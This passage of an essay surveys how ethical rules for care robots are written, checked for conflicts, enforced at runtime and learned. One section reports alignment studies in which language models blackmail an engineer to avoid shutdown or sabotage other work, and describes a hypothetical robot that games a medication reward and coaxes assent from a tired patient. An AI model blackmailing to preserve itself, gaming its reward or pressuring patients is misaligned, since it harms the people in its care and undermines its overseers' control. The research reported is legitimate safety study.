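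This gets help for the unconscious man but doesn't settle harder cases. A man with a head injury who mumbles "no", or answers "Where's my wife?", is responsive and hasn't assented, so the robot must wait a minute and is never obliged to call. Because the robot is for people with cognitive impairments, its designers should expect confused answers. They could add a rule that the robot asks again after a minute, or calls a carer who knows the person, but somebody has to decide how confused a person must be for the robot to set aside a "no".

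Refusals can also block alerts from devices that patients wear. Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, describe a network of body sensors that must alert a caregiver when a patient's health risk is high. Another rule blocks the alert if the patient wants privacy and hasn't agreed to the alert. They leave such conflicts to negotiation among the people concerned, but allow trade-offs only in "soft" ethics, such as autonomy and privacy, and not in "hard" ethics, such as safety and certification. That division is convenient for engineers, but it favors safety before the negotiation starts. A patient who would rather risk a heart attack at home than go back to hospital may not consider autonomy more negotiable than safety.

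### How software finds the faults

A person can find the clash between the fall and fire rules by hand, but thirty rules make 435 pairs to check, and some faults appear only when several rules act together. Researchers use two kinds of software to find these clashes and faults.

One kind of check compares rules in pairs. In *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) turn each rule into a small process that permits some sequences of events and excludes others, with time passing in equal steps. A program called a model checker then runs two of these processes side by side and explores the sequences that both permit. If it reaches a point where nothing more can happen, or where only time can pass, the two rules conflict, and the program prints the sequence that led there.

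Their example is a firefighting drone. When its battery is critically low and there is no sign of fire nearby, one rule requires it to fly home within a minute. Another forbids it from flying home for five minutes after it sounds its alarm, since people may be standing near its base. The model checker found a sequence in which these rules conflict. The battery runs low, the alarm sounds 13 seconds later, and another 47 seconds pass. The minute is then up, so the first rule requires the drone to fly home while the second still forbids it.

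The repaired fall rule has the same problem when the smoke alarm comes first, because a duty to call is already in force when a ban begins. By Getir Yaman and colleagues' definition, the rule still conflicts with the fire rule. Splitting the call would remove the conflict because, as they point out, rules with no events in common can't interfere with each other.

The other kind of software considers all the rules together. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, translate the whole set into logic. The program then searches for a course of events that obeys every rule and includes something the designers specified. If they specified something the robot must be able to do and no such course of events exists, the rules are too restrictive. If they specified something that must never happen and the program finds one,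 the rules are insufficient.

For example, one rule requires the robot to call support within 10 minutes of a user's fall. Another requires it to leave the user within 15 minutes of calling. The designers also want it to stay with a fallen person for at least 30 minutes. Comparing the two rules with each other would reveal no conflict. But the robot must call by minute 10 and leave by minute 25 at the latest, so it can never stay for 30 minutes. The program reports that the rules are too restrictive.

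The same method finds the fault that leaves the unconscious man without help, but only if somebody has specified that the robot must be able to call for help on behalf of an unresponsive person. Although a program can search far more sequences of events than a committee can, it can't add an aim that the committee forgot.

When no course of events fits, the program's proof shows which rules are responsible. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes a tool that turns this proof into a diagnosis that people without technical training can read, and reports a preliminary study with eight stakeholders. In nine case studies, Feng and colleagues had teams that included ethicists, lawyers, psychologists and engineers check 233 rules. The checks found 62 issues, about one for every four rules. Some issues are harmless, such as a rule that repeats what others already require, but the number suggests that careful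 people regularly write faulty rules.

### What the counterexample trace shows

Once the rules are consistent, engineers must check whether the robot follows them. In the last of Calinescu and colleagues' five stages, engineers draw the robot's design as a diagram of states and transitions. A model checker then compares what the design can do with what the rules allow. If the design can break a rule, the checker prints a counterexample trace, an ordered list of events that ends in the violation.

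Calinescu and colleagues imagine a team that has accidentally designed the robot to finish its current task before it responds to an emergency. In the trace, where each tick is a minute, the robot announces the meal, goes to fetch the ingredients, and detects the user on the floor. Three minutes later, it abandons the ingredients. After two more minutes, it establishes that the user assents, and then it calls. The call comes five minutes after the fall, although the rule allows four.

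The team can use the trace to see where to look. The robot does stop fetching the ingredients and does call, so each part of the design might pass its own test. The delay occurs only if the fall happens during an errand, a combination that a laboratory tester could easily miss.

Checking a design verifies only a model of the robot. If the real robot misidentifies a man on the floor as a pile of laundry in its camera images, it never registers the trigger, and it leaves him there without breaking the rule as implemented in its software. Getir Yaman and colleagues also define a measure as a question whose answer is always available immediately. That is realistic for room temperature, but asking a man in pain whether he wants help takes time, and he may change his mind.

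Mistakes can also enter when engineers turn a checked rule into a guardrail. Calinescu and colleagues say the guardrail for falls blocks the call unless the person assents or something more urgent applies, such as a smoke alarm. Giving fire priority would solve the remaining timing problem. But the description omits the condition about responsiveness, so a robot programmed literally from it would again leave the unconscious man without help. The omission is probably a slip in the wording, but it is a good reason to generate the guardrail from the checked rule itself and run the same checks on the result.

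### Enforcing rules while the robot runs

De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) built a guardrail of this kind, described in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*. It runs as a separate program beside the robot's software. One part turns sensor readings into conditions used in the rules, such as "the room is too warm". Another works out which response the rules require, and a third translates this response into tasks, which the robot carries out instead of what it had planned. Because the rules are in a separate file, staff can change them without rebuilding the rest of the robot.

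The team wrote nine rules for a robot that helps people with diabetes through exercise and meals in a rehabilitation centre. One rule covers the start of a training session. If the patient cares about privacy, the robot closes the door, unless the room is too warm, in which case it asks for permission to keep the door open. If the patient refuses, the robot closes the door, alerts a nurse and does not start the session. The rule respects the patient's wish for privacy even when that means missing a session.

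Four experts reviewed the rules in interviews. They found the rules generally clear and correct, and suggested changes that the team adopted, including the request for permission in the warm room. They disagreed about some of the ethics. Two thought the robot protects autonomy when it withholds medical data because the patient hasn't consented, while another saw this only as a legal requirement. All four were academics in fields related to computer science who had published on SLEEC rules, so their review is good evidence that the rules make sense to people who work on such rules. It is weak evidence that the rules suit a ward, because nurses or patients might have objected to different things.

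The team then ran 750 test cases with randomly chosen conditions, and the software selected the expected response every time, taking 76 milliseconds on average, a delay no patient would notice. In a separate test with artificial rule sets, evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. This growth is slow enough for the few dozen rules a care robot is likely to have.

The expected responses came from the same reading of the rules that the software uses, so the tests could not show whether that reading is a good one. At mealtimes, for example, the robot reminds a patient who isn't ready to eat. The rule has three exceptions:

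- If the patient is asleep, the robot gently wakes them.
- If the patient is in the REM stage of sleep, when most dreaming happens, the robot lets them sleep and informs a nurse.
- If the patient is at risk of dangerously low blood sugar, the robot alerts a nurse.

In De Sanctis and colleagues' software, an exception counts only if all the earlier ones also apply. If a patient is at risk but awake, the rule therefore reminds the patient to eat and does not alert a nurse. In Getir Yaman and colleagues' language, the last exception that applies takes priority whether or not the others apply, so the nurse would get the alert.

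De Sanctis and colleagues partly anticipate this. They discuss a similar exception for physical problems during exercise and say that the robot's ordinary software should deal with severe cases. But a doctor who approves the mealtime rule in plain English would probably expect the alert. The curtain rule gives the same results under both readings, so the field's usual example doesn't show the difference. A team that moves rules from one tool to another should test each exception separately.

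The researchers also tried one rule on a real humanoid robot called ARI. The robot showed a patient the next exercise and, where the rule required it, asked on its screen how the patient wanted to continue. This confirms that the guardrail can control a physical robot. But the prototype does not yet support time limits, so it could not enforce a rule that requires a call within four minutes.

### Conditions that come in degrees

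The curtain rule treats "dressed" and "highly distressed" as either true or false. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) instead uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1.

For dressing, the user gives each type of clothing a score. In their example, a top scores 0.4, trousers or a skirt 0.5, a nightgown 0.8, a dress 1 and a pair of socks 0.1. The robot adds up the scores, counting only the highest within each type, and considers her dressed if the total is at least 0.8. A T-shirt and trousers make 0.9, which is enough. A T-shirt and socks make 0.5, and more socks don't help. (The printed algorithm differs from the formula in counting equal scores only once. If she scored tops and trousers at 0.45 each, it would declare her undressed in both.)

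This approach lets a robot respect a cultural norm without knowing anyone's nationality. A woman who doesn't feel dressed without a headscarf could give her dress 0.6 and her scarf 0.3. Together they pass the threshold, but neither passes alone.

Distress is harder because the robot estimates it from her age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature. Each combination of readings points to low, medium or high distress, which count as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The robot takes an average, weighted by how well the readings fit each combination:

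*D* = Σ *wᵢDᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

Here *Dᵢ* is the level of distress that combination *i* indicates, and *wᵢ* is how well the readings fit that combination. If medium distress (0.5) has a weight of 0.55 and high distress (0.8) has a weight of 0.45, the result is 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.635, the same as in Assadi and Inverardi's example. They classify this as high distress because they set the threshold at 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains although the woman is undressed.

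By this formula, 0.635 is slightly closer to medium distress than to high. A score of exactly 0.6 could mean that medium distress has twice the weight of high. Setting the threshold is therefore a moral choice about how much evidence justifies exposing someone. A fever can also raise the score of a woman who is calm. Graded conditions work well when the user sets the scores herself, as with clothing. For distress, the robot should at least ask her whether she wants the curtains open before she is dressed.

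### An illustration with two national rule sets

Suppose two imaginary countries have rules for the same care robot that differ only in whose assent counts. In both, the robot can call an ambulance and the fire service separately, so the fire rule causes no trouble.

- Patient's assent: when someone is on the floor, call an ambulance within 4 minutes, unless the patient responds and does not assent; in that case, do not call for 4 minutes.
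- Family's assent: when someone is on the floor, call an ambulance within 4 minutes, unless the family's representative answers the phone and does not assent; in that case, do not call for 4 minutes.

The table shows which rule sets require a call. Where a set doesn't require one, it forbids a call for four minutes.

| | Representative assents | Representative refuses | Representative does not answer |
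|---|---|---|---|
| Patient assents | Both | Patient's assent only | Both |
| Patient refuses | Family's assent only | Neither | Family's assent only |
| Patient does not respond | Both | Patient's assent only | Both |

Each set is free of contradictions when checked separately. This is expected, since the sets have the same logical form and the program does not use the meanings of the measures' names. The program would also find the same faults in both. For instance, if the designers had left out the condition about answering the phone, a daughter in a meeting would block the ambulance, as an unconscious patient did under the original rule.

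If a manufacturer loaded both sets into one robot, the checker would report a conflict. In four of the nine situations, one set requires the call within four minutes and the other forbids it during that time. The program could print an example, such as a woman who wants an ambulance and a son who says no. This would help a company trying to satisfy two regulators with one product.

The check for insufficient rules cannot show which set is better, because it only compares the rules with a standard that someone entered. Suppose a designer rules out any case in which an unresponsive patient gets no call within four minutes. The program correctly passes the set based on the patient's assent and fails the family's set, because the representative can refuse while the patient lies unconscious. A designer in the other country might instead rule out any case in which the robot calls an ambulance within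 four minutes of the fall although the family's representative has refused. The program would then correctly give the opposite result.

Better software would not remove this limit. Townsend, Parnell and Getir Yaman (2025) note in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* that choosing to promote safety over autonomy takes a value judgement. There are good reasons to prefer the patient's assent here, since she is the one on the floor and her son may be worried about the bill. There are also reasons to involve the family when she is confused and they know what she would want. The logic of the rules does not represent any of these reasons, which are about the people involved.

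The list of things that must never happen therefore deserves as much public attention as the rules. If only the manufacturer writes it, a certificate that the robot passed every check is weak evidence that a patient would accept its conduct. A hospital that buys such a robot should ask for the list and let patients add to it.

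## Why norms cannot simply be hard-coded into a system that learns

Engineers hard-code the rules for falls, curtains and mealtimes, which means they write them before delivery as fixed instructions in the robot's program. But trained networks interpret the images and speech that those rules refer to, and in many talking robots a language model chooses the words. Critics say, for several different reasons, that norms cannot simply be hard-coded into such a machine. An engineering fix that addresses one of these reasons may not address the others.

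### No list of rules covers every case

In 1950 Alan Turing accepted that nobody can write rules for what a person should do in every conceivable situation. His example was a traffic light that shows red and green at once. Calinescu and colleagues quote his remark and add that it is hard to say when a set of rules and exceptions is sufficient.

Turing did not mean this as an argument against machines. He distinguished rules of conduct, which a person can consciously follow, from laws of behaviour, which describe how a person's body works. People could lack a complete set of rules of conduct and still be subject to laws of behaviour. Similarly, a trained network's arithmetic is fixed once training ends, but nobody could write out the rules of conduct it follows.

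The frame problem is a deeper reason why rules can't cover every situation. It began as a technical problem in logic-based artificial intelligence. If a robot moves a cup to the sink, classical logic lets it infer that the cup is in the sink, but not that the lamp is still on, unless someone has stated that moving cups doesn't affect lamps. Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, notes that researchers have largely solved this version. A wider, philosophical version remains, because almost any new information could affect what an agent should do.

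Suppose a robot is due to remind a woman to take her tablet. It may learn that she has just vomited, that the pharmacy has recalled the batch, or that her sister died an hour ago. The rule's author might have anticipated the first two, but there is no limit to the facts that could matter. The philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons conclude that general principles without exceptions cannot capture all of morality, though they allow that principles can capture part of it.

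Moral particularists, such as the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, deny that moral ability consists in applying principles to cases. In their view, the same feature can count in favour of an action in one case and against it in another. For example, if a remark would make a patient laugh, that is usually a reason for a robot to make it, but if the joke is about the incontinence of the man in the next bed, the laughter makes the remark worse. A good carer has learned to perceive this through upbringing and practice, much as people perceive that a face is sad.

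However, a robot with a narrow task doesn't need a complete theory of morality, so partial codification may be enough. Even a particularist can accept fixed rules for such a machine. Hospitals give new staff rules that are wrong in rare cases, because novices will probably make more mistakes by trying to spot the exceptions than by following the rules. Patients also benefit from knowing what a machine will do. A woman may be glad that the robot never touches her before she says yes, even if a touch without asking would sometimes have been kinder.

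Designers can add a final rule that the robot fetches a person in any situation the list doesn't cover. The rules then cover every situation, although at night there may be nobody to fetch. The robot also has to detect that a case is unusual, which brings back the frame problem. If nothing in its software connects a sister's death with tablets, it will treat that morning's reminder like any other.

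Robots could perhaps learn ethics as children do, from a few basic rules and a lot of correction, but they would make mistakes along the way. In *Ethical Machines?*, Tubert argues that either someone must codify ethics, which philosophers have not managed to do, or people must let machines make ethical mistakes, which they are unwilling to do. Microsoft, for example, took down its chatbot Tay after it learned to post racist messages, though people who post such messages often keep their accounts.

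The dilemma is less severe if designers distinguish small mistakes from serious ones. A robot can learn from a patient's irritation how long to wait between reminders, while a fixed rule forbids it from ever holding her down. Engineers then need to write fixed rules only against mistakes that nobody could tolerate.

In a 2023 philosophy article also called *Machine ethics*, Gonzalo Génova and two colleagues argue that any programmed ethics must do three difficult things: recognise who deserves moral consideration, foresee an action's results, and judge whether those results are good. On foreseeing results, they cite a proof by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will harm people.

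The proof uses a robot program that runs any given harmless calculation and, if the calculation ever finishes, tips a patient out of bed. The robot does harm exactly when the calculation finishes. A perfect harm checker could therefore tell whether any given calculation finishes, but Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

This theorem is less of an obstacle to verifying care robots than it sounds. A manufacturer has to verify only one robot, not all possible programs, and can choose a design simple enough to check. A typical trained network is hard to verify because its inputs are pixels and sounds, and nobody knows how to define harm, distress or consent in those terms. The theorem isn't the cause, since such a network finishes each calculation in a fixed number of steps.

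### Rules depend on what the robot recognises

Engineers deal with that difficulty by training the robot on examples to recognise distress or assent. A perfect rule can then fail if the robot misreads the situation. The repaired fall rule, for instance, requires a robot to call for help unless the person is responsive and does not assent. To apply it, the robot must judge whether someone is on the floor, whether that person responds, and whether the answer is yes.

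Suppose, with invented figures, that the robot misses 5% of falls. It mistakes 5% of unresponsive people for responsive ones, perhaps because a television answers its question, and hears no yes from them. It mistakes 2% of responsive people for unresponsive ones. Among the people it judges responsive, it misses 3% of those who say yes and hears a yes from 4% of those who refuse. In 1,000 falls, the results would be:

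| Person on the floor | Falls | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unresponsive | 100 | 10 get no call |
| Responsive and wants help | 300 | 23 get no call |
| Responsive and refuses help | 600 | 34 get a call they refused |

The robot fails 67 people in all. Engineers can reduce the worst of these failures by rewriting the rule so that the exception applies only when the robot hears a clear no, instead of whenever it fails to hear a yes from someone who seems responsive. If the robot never mistakenly heard a no, the number of unresponsive people who got no call would drop from 10 to 5, and the number who wanted help but got no call would drop from 23 to 15. These remaining 20 people had falls that the robot never noticed. But if the robot missed one refusal in ten, unwanted calls would rise from 34 to 57.

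Most people would probably accept that exchange, but it is a moral judgement about how bad an unwanted ambulance is. The judgement can be written as a formula. Let *p* be the probability that the person needs the call, and let a missed call be *M* times as bad as an unwanted one. Calling is better when *pM* > 1 − *p*, which means when

*p* > 1 / (1 + *M*)

If a missed call is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary one, the robot should call when the probability of a fall is above about 2%. If it is four times as bad, the threshold is 20%. Training data on falls cannot supply this ratio, *M*.

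Timing is another problem. Calinescu and colleagues point out that consent may need renewing only after days or weeks, whereas a robot's sensors and software work in fractions of a second. Suppose a washing robot checks once a second whether the patient still agrees, and wrongly detects a withdrawal of consent in 0.1% of checks. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false withdrawal in a ten-minute wash is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 45%. Engineers could require several such readings in a row before the robot stops, but it would then respond more slowly to a real "no".

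In practice the errors will not be independent. If speech recognition fails on a man whose stroke has slurred his words, it will probably fail on him every morning. An average error rate would hide this, so a test should report results separately for the people the robot is most likely to misread.

A robot must recognise many things to follow even the simplest medical norm. Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023) say in *Designing robots that do no harm* that a robot needs a catalogue of harms, including harms to dignity, before it can avoid them. One of these researchers is building a catalogue that links the properties of objects to the vulnerabilities of the people nearby. Such a catalogue could list a loose rug as a hazard for a woman with a walking frame but not for her grandson. A surgical robot must also recognise that the planned incision is acceptable but a nicked artery is not.

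These errors are a poor reason to abandon explicit rules, because a robot that learned all its conduct from examples would use the same cameras and microphones. With an explicit rule, engineers can at least test separately how well the robot recognises an unresponsive person, and identify which reading caused a failure.

### A trained network has no line of code for a norm

Misselhorn points out that when a system learns its conduct from examples, no component of it embodies its moral capacities. Training spreads what a large network learns over many numbers at once, so nobody can find the one that stands for "don't press a patient who has said no" and edit it the way an engineer can change four minutes to three in a file of rules.

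Hospitals trust nurses on the basis of their training, references and conduct, even though a nurse's brain has no such line either. But hospitals have long experience of how people with that training behave, and nobody can change a nurse's habits overnight, whereas a software update can change the behaviour of every copy of a robot at once.

Research on language models shows that developers find such changes hard to control. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning (training by reward) and proposes a way to measure the pressures responsible. Developers would need such a measure less if they could already predict these changes reliably.

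Removing bad examples is not a dependable remedy. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted traits that Google's Gemini picked up from another model's example answers, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail people in a contrived test. Removing some small sets of questions from the training data did not eliminate these two traits, but having a different model answer those questions did. The traits had largely come from the model that wrote the examples, but the researchers could not trace them to particular answers. A hospital that deleted every conversation in which a carer pressured a patient might therefore still get a robot that pressures patients.

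The best engineering response is to keep the most important norms in guardrails outside the network, where retraining does not change them. Guardrails give less protection if they fail in the same cases as the network. Suppose, with invented figures, that the network proposes a forbidden action once in 1,000 decisions and the guardrail misses one in 100 of those. Together they let through one forbidden action in 100,000 decisions. But if both rely on the same camera, and a wrong reading of the image misleads both every time, the rate stays at one in 1,000. An independent pressure sensor could therefore add more safety than a second program that analyses the same images.

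Guardrails also cover only what engineers can express as a check. They can stop a robot from touching someone who has said no, but they will not reliably stop it from sounding impatient. The manufacturer has to rely on training for conduct of that kind and retest the robot after every update.

### The letter of a rule and its point

A system that learns by reward may satisfy a rule and still defeat the rule's purpose. Suppose a robot is rewarded whenever a patient takes her tablets, but may remind her at most twice an hour. It may learn to park in front of the television with the dispenser open, which doesn't count as a reminder. If it needs her assent to call her son, it may learn to ask "You'd like me to call him, wouldn't you?" when she is most tired, and speech recognition would correctly record a yes. The robots that threw the patient in AIREC's simulated training showed a cruder version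 of this problem.

Designers can forbid each trick after they discover it, but the system may then find another. It is usually better to remove the incentive. Under China's new guidelines, for example, developers of companion robots should not optimise for longer use. Similarly, a manufacturer could stop rewarding a robot for the number of tablets taken and instead ask patients or a nurse, some days later, whether the reminders were helpful and respectful. This is harder to game, though a robot might still learn to charm the people who answer.

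A more ambitious approach is to teach the system the reasons for the rule. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested something close to this at Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. They used fictional dilemmas in which a model could reach a goal unethically, such as by sabotaging another system's work or blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in 22% of the tests.

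The team first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of good conduct in dilemmas very similar to the tests. This only reduced misbehaviour to 15%. When the example answers discussed the ethics of the choice more often, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. The team then tried conversations in which the model advised a user facing a dilemma. These looked much less like the tests, but they matched the best result from the test-like examples with about one twenty-eighth of the text.

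The model trained on the advice conversations also did best on a separate automated audit of its behaviour, whereas training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on such audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on similar dilemmas can therefore hide a problem, because it improves the test score without improving conduct much elsewhere. In other experiments, training on stories about well-behaved AIs together with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

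These results suggest that reasons help, but they don't isolate reasons as the cause, because the better answers may have differed from the ordinary ones in other ways too. Misbehaviour was 19% when the team left out a final step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit the constitution, so advice on dilemmas is not enough if the advice is mediocre. The reasons were also explanations written for the user, and may differ from what produces the model's choices.

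Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more pessimistic about training in general. Lindsey, who works on the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, says that training meant to align a model with its developers' values often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that a recent Claude model is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so checking the written reasoning may reveal less. The team is therefore working on monitors that inspect the model's internal activity.

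Some training does carry over to situations it did not cover. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known failings of language models, such as deception and flattery. The best methods reduced the failings on tests that the agents had not trained for and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also outperformed methods from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But public tests for these failings already existed. A manufacturer that wants a robot to notice when encouragement turns into pressure would first have to devise a good test for that.

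Kutasov and colleagues, and Lindsey, studied language models, not care robots. Their results apply mostly to the part of a robot that talks or plans in words, and much less to a network that controls an arm, which may have no language in which to learn a reason. But they raise a doubt about one part of Calinescu and colleagues' process, the training on labelled examples such as falls with and without assent, because this training may help mainly with falls like those in the examples. It would be worth testing whether the robot does better if it also learns to explain to a worried daughter why her father's refusal counts, and when it no longer does.

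### Robot constitutions

In Isaac Asimov's 1942 story *Runaround*, a robot has to fetch fuel from a dangerous place. One law requires it to obey and another to protect itself, so it runs in circles around the fuel. In 2009, roboticists explained that they could not build Asimov's laws into a robot because the laws are in English, and asked "how the heck do you program that?" Language models have largely removed that obstacle. An engineer can now put rules in ordinary English at the start of a model's instructions, and the model can compare a proposed action with them.

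Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind call such a set of rules a robot constitution in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). They generated their rules from data. Given a photograph of an ordinary home or office, one model suggested a dangerous addition, such as a small child beside the robot, and another edited it into the picture. A model then invented tasks for the scene, wrote good and bad instructions for each, and added rules against the bad ones. The team also used hospital injury reports to generate questions about situations such as a 68-year-old woman standing on a chair to reach a shelf.

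The team measured how often a model agreed with people about whether an instruction was undesirable. With the best generated constitution, the model agreed 84.3% of the time, more often than with constitutions written by people or with none. Software could also amend the rules to make them more nuanced, which raised agreement for one generated constitution from 68.7% to 80.6%.

A score of 84.3% means that the model's answers differed from people's on about one question in six. The rate for everyday actions could differ, because the questions concentrate on risky situations, and newer models may do better. Some of the mismatches may not be errors, because people voted on the right answers and a model could lose points for giving the answer a reasonable minority chose. The benchmark therefore has the same limits as the survey about Annie's medicine.

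Constitutions answer some of the objections to hard-coding quite well. A rule such as "address potential hazards" can apply to a hazard that nobody listed, and a patient or an inspector can read it without learning a programming language. Rules need adapting to local law, culture and administration, so Sermanet and colleagues do not propose one constitution for the world. A hospital could edit a sentence about who may be told a diagnosis without retraining the system.

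The meaning of "hazard" in a robot's constitution depends on the model interpreting it, so that meaning may change when the manufacturer switches to a new model, even if the text stays the same. Sermanet and colleagues found that a long, prescriptive constitution held up better than short, general ones when the underlying model was adversarial or compromised. They also note that researchers have already manipulated language models in commercial robots into unsafe behaviour. For actions such as restraining a patient, a constitution should therefore supplement a guardrail outside the model, not replace it.

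### Following a rule and being a moral agent

Even a robot with excellent rules and no perception errors might not be ethical in the way a person is. Génova and colleagues argue that ethics is more than solving problems by following a code, because people also work out which problems are worth solving. They favour virtue ethics, the tradition from Aristotle about what it is to be a good person, and say that it is hard to translate into rules or calculations. On this view, a robot that waits for someone to agree before washing them isn't considerate, even though a considerate nurse would do the same thing.

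The objection is plausible, but it doesn't show that the robot should stop waiting, because the patient benefits from the pause whether or not the robot has a good character.

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018), Aimee van Wynsberghe, who designed the hypothetical wee-bot, and Scott Robbins go further. They argue against building machines that reason morally and reject the usual reasons for building them. They answer the claim that such machines are inevitable by distinguishing being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home doesn't need to reason about ethics. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, doesn't need to either, because a human operator makes the decision.

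If the aim is to prevent harm, they say, engineers should build safe machines and call them safe, not moral. Lawnmowers, for example, have guards to prevent injuries and don't need moral reasoning. If a robot is too complex to predict, people can restrict where it works. They add that moral language may mislead patients into believing that the robot cares about them. They recommend a moratorium on selling robots with supposed ethical reasoning until someone gives better reasons for building them.

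In their full response, *Making moral machines* (2021), Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan argue that robots will need moral skills as they enter richer social settings, and that there are strong reasons to keep developing such machines responsibly.

Hutler and colleagues offer an argument that fits health care particularly well, though they do not address the moratorium. Under their "Partnership Principle", people may not hand a task to an autonomous robot unless they reasonably believe the robot will do it without violating their own duties. A nurse who must not harm a patient can't escape that duty by sending a machine. If the robot works without supervision, the duty must therefore be built into its design. They do not hold the robot morally responsible, and they would leave ethically complex tasks to trained people. They also doubt that a robot should judge whether a patient's decision is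 fully autonomous, although a human carer sometimes has to.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins are right that a maker should not market a rule about curtains as a conscience. But "safe" is not a neutral replacement for "moral". In their own example, an old person at home asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. Refusing may be safer, but fetching it respects the person's choice, so a robot that always does the safer thing has a moral judgment built into it, that safety matters more than choice. The same conflict arises with the father who has chest pain and doesn't want his daughter to know. Someone has to decide beforehand whether the robot calls her, and he should be able to find out what they decided before he tells the robot about the pain.

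## Learning norms from cases and from the patient

The robot could infer a rule for the father with chest pain from similar cases that people have already judged, or from his own answers to questions about what matters to him, so a designer wouldn't have to write one. The robot would then copy somebody's judgement, perhaps a philosopher's, a care worker's or the father's own.

### Duties that can outweigh one another

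The philosopher W. D. Ross argued in 1930 that people have several basic duties, none of which always comes first. He listed seven: keeping promises, making amends, returning favours, treating people as they deserve, doing good, avoiding harm and improving oneself. Each is a prima facie duty, meaning that it holds unless a stronger duty outweighs it in a given case. For example, a nurse who has promised a patient a cup of tea should break the promise if the man in the next room has fallen.

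Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty is stronger when duties conflict. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, objected that this lets people rationalise doing whatever they feel like. They wanted a principle for resolving these conflicts, so they had a program learn one from cases on which ethicists agree.

Their program, MedEthEx, advises health workers only on whether to accept a competent adult's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. An ethicist scores both actions on avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy, from −2 for a serious violation of the duty to +2 for fulfilling it completely. Trying again always scores −1 on autonomy, because it challenges the patient without forcing anything on them. Accepting scores +2 on autonomy if the worker believes the refusal is fully autonomous and +1 if not. A fully autonomous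 refusal requires enough understanding, no outside pressure such as a lack of money, and no inner obstacle such as pain or an irrational fear.

### Four patients and a learned principle

Anderson and colleagues trained the program on the cases of four patients. One refuses an antibiotic on long-standing religious grounds, although he will probably die of his infection without it. Another refuses a medicine that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because he has heard false rumours about it. A man with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he doesn't have cancer. The last has a large but harmless growth on his face and refuses safe surgery. He has resigned himself to being an outcast, and his doctor thinks he is depressed.

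| Patient | Try again (harm, good, autonomy) | Accept (harm, good, autonomy) | Ethicists' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious refusal | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
| False rumours | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
| Denial of cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
| Growth on the face | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

Adding up the scores does not reproduce these verdicts. For the religious man, trying again totals 3 and accepting his refusal totals −2, yet the ethicists would accept it.

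Giving the duties different weights doesn't help either. Let *h*, *g* and *a* be positive weights for avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. For the religious man, accepting is 4 points worse on harm, 4 worse on good and 3 better on autonomy, so the verdict requires 3*a* > 4*h* + 4*g*. For the man who denies his cancer, trying again is 2 points better on harm and on good but 2 worse on autonomy, so the verdict requires *a* < *h* + *g*. No positive weights satisfy both conditions.

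The team therefore used inductive logic programming, a method that searches for logical conditions that cover all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. Let Δ*H*, Δ*G* and Δ*A* be the amounts by which one action outscores the other on harm, good and autonomy. The program learned that an action is preferable if at least one of these lines is true:

- Δ*A* ≥ 3
- Δ*H* ≥ −1, Δ*G* ≥ −3 and Δ*A* ≥ −1
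- Δ*H* ≥ 1 and Δ*A* ≥ −2
- Δ*G* ≥ 3 and Δ*A* ≥ −2

The health worker should try again only if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would cause some harm or forfeit a great benefit.

This kind of conflict has 18 possible cases, given three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy (3 × 3 × 2). The principle covers the 14 cases not used to train the program. It calls for accepting all nine fully autonomous refusals and for trying again to persuade the patient in seven of the other nine cases.

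Most of the moral difficulty is therefore in the autonomy score. If the man with the growth has accepted how his face looks, he scores +2 and the worker should leave him alone. If he is depressed, he scores +1 and the worker should try again. A person has to judge which is true before the program can give any advice. The verdicts came from the work of the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the team's own ethicist, so MedEthEx copies very few "experts".

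### What the Nao robot did

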